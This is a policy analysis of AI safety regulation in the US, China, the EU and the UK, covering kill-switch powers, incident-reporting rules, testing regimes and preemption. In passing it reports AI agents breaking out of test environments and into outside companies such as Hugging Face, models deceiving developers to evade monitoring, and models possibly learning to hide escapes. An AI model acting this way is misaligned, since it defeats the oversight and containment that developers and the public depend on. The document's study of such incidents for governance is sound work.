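Steps short of a complete shutdown matter more as other organisations come to depend on a model. If a bank uses a model to screen payments for fraud and a grid operator uses the same one to sort alarms, shutting it down without notice would deprive both of a tool that their staff may no longer be able to work without. The shutdown could then cause the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. A limit on new customers, followed by a few days' notice before anything stricter, would give the bank and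 the grid operator time to switch to another system. An official whose only option is a complete shutdown may also hesitate too long, because a mistaken shutdown would do so much damage.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act takes this approach despite its name. Lieu and his co-sponsors introduced it the same week OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security act against AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* lists four measures of increasing severity: reducing a model's abilities, limiting access to it, suspending it, and shutting it down. Companies would also have to preserve the model's weights and automatic logs after certain incidents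 so that investigators could work out what had happened.

Lieu cited the danger from the models and the White House's recent restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as reasons for the bill, according to his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*.

The mildest measure may be difficult to carry out because programming and hacking skills overlap. A developer might be unable to reduce a model's hacking ability without harming its programming ability, and would then have to rely on filters that attackers can sometimes evade. Limiting access is easier because the developer already controls its customers' accounts.

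The FRONTIER Act also allows partial measures but does not rank them. The Secretary could restrict a model only for particular people or uses, or only until it had certain safeguards. In June, such an order might have kept Mythos available to American cyber defenders from the start.

If Congress passed both bills in their July forms, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to that section of the Act. Homeland Security's new power might therefore be unusable in the most serious cases, unless Congress added a cross-reference.

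The same clause is meant to prevent improvised restrictions like the one in June, but it may not succeed. It applies only when the government acts wholly or in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could argue that it was keeping a hacking tool away from foreigners, and that the danger fell short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Officials worried about a smaller danger could still use export law, which gives the company fewer safeguards than the procedure the Act requires for an imminent catastrophe. Congress could close this gap by extending the clause to any restriction based on a model's abilities.

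### The stalled Senate talks

In September, the main AI safety bill in the Senate was separate from these. The majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

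The draft combined a power to block releases with a duty of care, which Stan described as requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

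A duty of care lets developers choose their own methods, which are later judged for reasonableness. This suits a technology that changes quickly, because Congress does not have to choose tests that may be obsolete in a year. But the duty is hard to enforce before anyone gets hurt, because officials have no standard for how much caution is enough. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

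In its letter of 16 September, the coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate for stricter terms. It wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards, and it wanted compulsory independent audits. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill.

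Limited time and the president were obstacles to legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus in mid-September and continued opposition to regulation from Trump. A day later, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the November elections was almost gone. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

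The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar both told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", meaning a committee vote in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Later that day Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord, which gave senators who disliked compulsory rules an alternative to cite.

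The individual bills have not advanced far either. The U.S. Senate has taken no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since sending it to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. Warner's July bill went to the same committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)*. In the House, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). He also wanted to add rules on keeping models contained, in response to the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

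Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take the majority that month. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported that the coalition Chamber of Progress hopes Democrats will pay more attention to consumer protection and to sharing the benefits of AI.

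## Compulsory checks already in force in China and the European Union

While Congress debates, developers in China and the EU already work under compulsory rules. China checks public AI services before they launch, and mostly examines their output. The EU has one set of duties for developers of the largest models and another for systems with risky uses. It has been able to enforce the first set since August 2026, but has postponed most of the second until December 2027.

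### Filing a chatbot in China

China's interim rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that helps firms publish software in China, explains that such a service must undergo a security assessment and a separate procedure for its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces both requirements.

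A company launching a chatbot in China needs a full filing if it built the model, fine-tuned it or runs its own copy. If the chatbot only passes users' questions to another company's filed model, the company registers the application instead, which is a lighter procedure. Provincial offices handle most of these registrations and issue a launch number at the end, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*.

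For a full filing, the company first assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. It sends the assessment report to the local cyberspace office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials read the documents and put questions to the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the CAC in Beijing for a final decision. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, notes that the company must then display the model's name and filing number to users.

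The filing procedure works much like a licence. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially those that have many users or produce illegal content. App stores must also check compliance before they list a service. AI companions with a million registered users need a further security assessment.

The number of services has grown quickly. The figures below come from Cui (2025) in China Daily; Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*; MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026); and AppInChina.

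| End of | Services with a full filing | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | no figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |

In the first half of 2026 the CAC completed 240 filings, or about two every working day. Provincial offices share the work, but at that rate no regulator could give each service a test that takes months to prepare, such as Zero Energy. The system also does not cover most of the uses that concern Washington. A Chinese bank, power company or army unit that uses a model only internally does not have to file, because the requirement applies only to services offered to the public.

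### Political content and safety in the Chinese tests

The main testing document is the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, which a national standards committee issued on 29 February 2024. It covers the training material, the model, the company's security measures and the assessment itself, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The document became the basis of a national standard in 2025. Wang and colleagues write that authorities refer to such standards when they interpret and enforce the rules.

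The 2024 text lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of "core socialist values", including inciting people to overthrow the state and damaging the country's image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover commercial wrongdoing, personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. When it draws 1,000 of them at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

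Most of the American bills have no such pass marks, but these are loose, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. They also measure something different from the tests that CAISI and AISI run. The document tells companies to be careful with models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to watch for help with malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

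The Chinese checks are partly about ordinary safety, since a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or leaks personal data can hurt someone, but they have little to do with the dangers that American lawmakers cite. DeepSeek offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, so a version of its model has presumably been through the procedure, yet one of its models answered nearly every malicious request in NIST's jailbreak test. Both results could be correct, because the Chinese procedure tests a service with its keyword filters in place, mainly by asking it questions, while NIST's testers tried to break the model's safeguards.

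On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency promised to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, which the country still lacks, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The news aggregator AiSeek reported in *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) that the law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, and that officials also plan safety standards running from development to deployment. Unlike the filing system, standards for development could apply to a model before any public service uses it.

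But the announcement came with no draft and no timetable. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, had already included a promise to strengthen monitoring and assessment of AI risks. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes this as a general clause that might lead to further rules. Until a draft appears, it is unclear whether the new law would require tests for hacking or loss of control, or mainly give the existing content rules a stronger legal basis.

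### European duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. A model counts as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

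Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, sets out four extra duties for these developers. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
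- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attackers.

Under the EU AI Act, developers test their own models. The Act sets no pass mark for dangerous abilities and does not require approval before release. Many details are in a code of practice that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. For instance, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, and must give those people enough staff, money and computing power. A developer that rejects the code must show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

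If the AI Office is dissatisfied, it can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can get access through an interface or to the source code. The Commission can then ask for better protection, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

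This power is in some ways broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act, which requires the Commerce Secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk and renew an order every 90 days. The European text requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", and sets no expiry date.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received one, though the Commission has not published a full list. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) called this warning new in connection with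 specific incidents.

The incidents were the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and they exposed a problem in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies at all, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

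The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The lawyer writing in Huxiu argues that this leaves unreleased models outside the rules even when they are dangerous. But the Act also requires developers to address risks that stem from "development", and the duty to notify can begin during training, so the Act could plausibly be read as covering unreleased models too. A court may have to decide between the two readings. Until it does, Europe has much the same gap in covering internal use as several of the American bills.

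### High-risk systems and self-assessment

The Act also covers particular uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. Its high-risk list includes systems meant as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that price life and health insurance for individuals.

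The credit list does not include models that score loans to companies or detect financial fraud. The 2026 amendments say that a system used only to improve performance or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The small electricity-demand forecaster described earlier might therefore be exempt if it only saved fuel, but covered if a bad forecast could cut off a hospital's power. A supplier can also claim an exemption for a listed system that does a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human decision, as long as the supplier records its reasoning. It cannot claim this exemption for a system that profiles people, which in practice will include most consumer credit scoring.

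Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier must carry out a conformity assessment to check it against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. For infrastructure and credit systems, the supplier does this itself, and no outside body has to take part. The supplier reviews its own quality controls and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies, and attaches the CE mark. An outside assessment is already compulsory for some biometric systems, and the Commission could extend that requirement to infrastructure and credit through secondary legislation.

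Self-assessment costs little, and the supplier knows the system better than an inspector would, but the supplier also stands to gain from passing its own product. The rules rely mostly on punishing suppliers afterwards. National authorities can evaluate a suspect system and order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. Fines for breaking the main duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A substantial change to the system also requires a new assessment.

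None of this applies yet to power companies or lenders. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act before then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the amending law was published on 24 July and took effect three days later.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | Since 2 August 2026 |
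| Compliance by general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Listed high-risk uses, including infrastructure and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside certain regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that suppliers had no technical standards to assess themselves against. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still writing the rest. An American law that required testing before anyone had agreed on the tests could be delayed for the same reason.

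A credit model already in use before December 2027 comes under the EU's AI Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private lender could therefore keep an old model unchanged and never assess it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### The exclusion of defence

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even when a private company supplies them. This excludes a targeting program built for an army, but not a logistics program that the same company sells to both armies and supermarkets. The exclusion covers systems rather than models, so the developer of a general-purpose model sold to the public would still have to meet the duties on systemic risk if an army were among its customers.

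European governments kept control of military AI because EU law leaves national security to member states. Neither the Chinese nor the European system provides evidence about compulsory testing of military AI, although national security is the main argument in Washington for a mandate.

### The United Kingdom's institute

Britain has a stronger testing body than the United States but does not make testing compulsory. The UK AI Security Institute can examine a new model only if the developer agrees. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Britain also has no power to halt a release.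 MPs were already concerned in 2024 about reports that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The government later agreed that binding rules were needed and promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But the stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary role, and *Guardrails for growth* found in November that Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety.

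### Evidence of effects

*Delays.* China publishes the services that complete a filing, but not how many applied, how many it rejected or how long they waited. The growth from 64 filings to 988 shows that the procedure has not stopped companies from launching chatbots, but not how many more they would have launched without it or how much it delayed each one. In Europe, developers do not wait for approval under the Act, so any delay would come from their own preparation or from caution about enforcement. No public figures separate such delays from ordinary commercial timing.

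Companies have kept some AI products out of Europe, but the best-known cases are poor evidence that testing rules were the reason. In 2024 Apple postponed several AI features there, citing the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and Meta held back a model that handles both images and text, mainly over uncertainty about personal data. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not begin until 2025. In September 2026 the Commission would not say which versions of the models involved in the summer's incidents were available in the EU, Cornelißen reported.

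According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission has estimated that compliance will cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A bank with 20 such systems would pay roughly €480,000 to €810,000. The rules do not yet apply, so nobody can compare this estimate with actual costs. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mainly bought time. There is no comparable estimate for the testing duties on the largest models, though an extra round of evaluations would cost little compared with the billions that some developers spend on training.

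The record of both systems is weakest on finding defects. China's known enforcement mostly concerns content. Chambers cites the prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic output. The AI Office has asked questions about incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed. There is no public example of regulators in either system finding a dangerous ability that the developer had missed, or of a European fine or recall under the rules for general-purpose models. Regulators may have obtained fixes in private, since much of the correspondence in both systems is confidential. Still, most of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour in frontier models comes from voluntary testing and from the companies.

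Better evidence is due in Europe by 2 August 2028. By then, the Commission must report on whether the AI Office has enough power and staff, and a wider review must cover the fines imposed and the number of companies that have entered the market since the rules began.

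## What developers must disclose, and to whom

Three American states have passed laws that require some disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois will phase in its law by January 2028. Under these laws, developers must tell the public and state authorities about dangerous abilities and serious incidents. A bank or utility that buys a model receives little information beyond what the public gets.

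### The three state laws

The three laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. They all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and define catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does. They place heavier duties on "large" developers, meaning those with group revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California act in a database of AI laws.

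| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Filing on who owns the developer | None | Every two years | Every year, from 2027 |
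| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These fines apply only to large developers. $1 million is less than a day's revenue even for a company that only just counts as large. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so. The FRONTIER Act would fine any frontier developer up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

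New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives its maximum fines as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The earlier bill would also have barred companies from releasing models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, but the final text leaves this out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says that SB 53 lacks this limit and that a federal law should have it.

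### What the public gets

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what protections it adds, how it guards unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The laws set no minimum standard for any of this, but a developer must follow the framework it has published, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. A developer can lower its standards as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

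A company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises, because "We test for cyber risks as appropriate" is much harder to break than "we run every model through two cyber ranges before our staff use it".

Each new or substantially modified model also needs a transparency report by the day of its release. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside testers were involved. They can put all this in a system card, the long document many already publish with a major model. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

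Researchers can use these reports to compare companies, and journalists can notice when a test in last year's report is missing from this year's. But the public may see the report only once the model is on sale, which is too late to influence that release. Private citizens can't sue over violations in New York or Illinois, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines.

### What the authorities get

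Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is the only routine disclosure that anyone outside the company receives before a model is released. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

These summaries and the incident reports are confidential and exempt from the states' public-records laws. Officials can pass incident reports to other agencies, including federal ones. The public gets an annual report with anonymised totals, which California must produce from January 2027. There are so few large developers that even anonymous details could identify one, so these reports may contain little detail.

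A state official who learns that a company's staff are using a dangerous model can warn the federal government, but none of the three laws lets the official order the company to stop using it.

Employees are another source of information. California forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger to the authorities, but the term covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The state's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports a violation, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. The gap matters because SB 53 makes so few dangerous things illegal. The June draft of the federal bill protected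 whistleblowers, but the July version dropped this.

### What customers get

An electricity company that uses a frontier model to sort its alarms would want to know how often the model misreads an alarm, which failures other customers have found, and when the developer is about to change the model. The state laws give the company the public transparency report, which covers intended uses and catastrophic risks.

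The developer must issue a new report after a substantial modification. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An update that made the model worse at reading alarms, but no better at hacking, would not require a new report. The company using the model might learn of the problem only when its engineers noticed more mistakes.

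The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build AI systems on them enough documentation to understand the models' abilities and limits. An American buyer has to negotiate for this in its contract. Useful terms would include notice before any update, the right to stay on the old version while the buyer repeats its acceptance tests, and prompt warning of failures elsewhere. A large bank can probably get such terms, but a rural water utility may have to accept the standard contract.

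Defence and infrastructure customers may receive a model before its report is published. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer delay publication while it supplies the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, if it sends the report to the Commerce Department. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### What counts as an incident

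All three state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. An incident without injury or damage counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

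The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. The difference is large in practice.

| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign agency copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report |
| An agent escapes a test and breaks into another company, injuring nobody | Only if it deceived its developer in the way described above | Report, if this is "loss of control" |
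| A model's mistaken forecast causes a blackout | Probably no report | Probably no report |

The second row resembles the July incident in which one of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident did more than any other to get Congress interested in reporting, but the state laws might not have required OpenAI to report it. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

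The proposed federal reporting deadline has also become shorter. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft allowed 15 days, as California does, and did not make deception a trigger for reporting. The July bill does, and it allows 72 hours. If a developer learned on 4 March that an agent had broken into an outside network, it would have until 7 March to report this under a 72-hour rule, 19 March under a 15-day rule and 3 April under a 30-day rule. A month is a long time to wait if the agent used a flaw in software that other companies also use. Early reports will be incomplete and sometimes wrong, so the state laws and the federal bill let developers amend them.

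Reporting deadlines are too long to help stop an attack in progress. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardest test network in under 16 hours, so even a report due within 72 hours is mainly useful for warning later targets.

When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, and under the federal bill, it starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company can't gain time by prolonging its investigation. All of these rules depend on developers looking for incidents thoroughly. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the break-ins by its models, which had happened in January.

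### Would reporting every escape swamp the regulator?

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control". On a broad reading, the term would cover every case in which an agent leaves its test environment, even briefly. Critics could argue that a duty to report all such cases would bury officials in trivial reports and encourage companies to test less.

Figures from the summer's incidents suggest that the number of reports would depend almost entirely on how a reportable incident is defined. Agents took unauthorised actions against outsiders in 10 of AISI's 122 test runs. A developer that carried out 10,000 similar runs a year and had to report at the same rate would file about 820 reports, or 16 a week. But Anthropic knew of only four actual break-ins by its models after searching roughly 481 million transcripts. If only those counted, the regulator might receive a few reports a year from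 each company.

An agency with staff to read the reports could manage even the higher number. NASA's aviation safety programme handles roughly 100,000 reports a year, mostly about events that hurt nobody. Commerce's testing centre would struggle on its $10 million budget. The bill requires officials to review every report from a developer, but specifies little about the contents beyond the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A sensible compromise would be to require developers to report within 72 hours when a model reaches an outsider's systems or defeats their monitoring, and to submit a quarterly count of escapes that a second barrier contained.

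A more serious worry is that the bill could discourage testing. A company that deliberately tests whether its model can break out of a sandbox will see more escapes than one that never checks. The bill exempts such tests from the deception trigger, but not from the one for loss of control. Congress could extend the exemption to tests in which the model stays inside an outer barrier. It could also follow the example of aviation, where pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Without a change like these, a developer has a reason to test less, or to train its model until escapes stop appearing in the logs. After such training, the model may have stopped escaping, or it may only have become better at hiding its escapes.

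### Trade secrets, free speech and unverified claims

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the state laws, they decide what to remove, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. An official reading the public version can't tell whether a redaction hides a valuable training method or an embarrassing test result. The FRONTIER Act would largely solve this by giving the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. However, the Act is inconsistent about audit reports. Under one clause the department receives only the redacted version, while another seems to require the full one.

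The First Amendment poses a harder problem because it limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online services assess how they might expose children to harmful content, even though those reports would have gone to the state in confidence. Courts are more lenient when a business has to disclose plain facts about its product, so an incident report with a date and a description looks fairly safe from challenge. A framework that sets out a company's views on catastrophic risk is more open to challenge, although a state could reply that it is asking about weapons and hacking rather than lawful speech.

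Another complaint is that disclosure without verification lets companies judge their own compliance, which is largely true under SB 53. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first such state requirement. The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties under the act and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass, as it could with the auditors under the September accord.

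California chose an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting that approach into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but conclude that verification needs work. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider the state's early choices especially important, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incoming reports.

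The narrow incident definition supports the contributors' point about missing information. One contributor has since joined the California office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. Their closeness to the subject gives them unusual expertise, and gives some of them an interest in the outcome.

### Telling the government first

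Publishing a model's weaknesses can help attackers, and some discoveries are themselves dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected.

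The early notice seems to have been useful. Three days before the announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those newer standards, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). British officials, briefed by the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. When researchers find an ordinary software flaw, they usually tell the maintainer privately and publish once there is a fix. A weakness in widely used cryptography has no single maintainer, and replacing the algorithms can take years, so the case for telling the government first is stronger.

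But the companies acted voluntarily. Finding a mathematical weakness is not a critical safety incident under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, and a transparency report is not due until a model is released. A less careful developer could have published the method or sold it. The arrangement also gave the news to the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them. Banks now know they should hurry, but not which systems to replace first. A law could require developers to report such discoveries to a defensive agency, and require the agency to brief operators of critical systems by a set date.

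### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on a subject it regulates, because valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The White House then tried to weaken those laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, as IAPP reported. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

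The June draft would override state laws for three years. According to a document from Representative Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the national rules. The July bill's override is narrower, but it still covers transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

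Supporters want one set of rules instead of what Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork. So far, the state laws are rather alike. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer could satisfy New York, California and Illinois by reporting incidents within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and filling in some extra forms, which is a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. California and New York can also accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of their own, and Illinois can do so if the federal rules also require audits. Congress could therefore remove much of the duplication without overriding state law.

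The better argument for a federal override is that other states may later write laws that really conflict. Among opponents, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling", leaving states unable to respond to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Daily Herald reported that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, blamed Congress for the states having to act at all.

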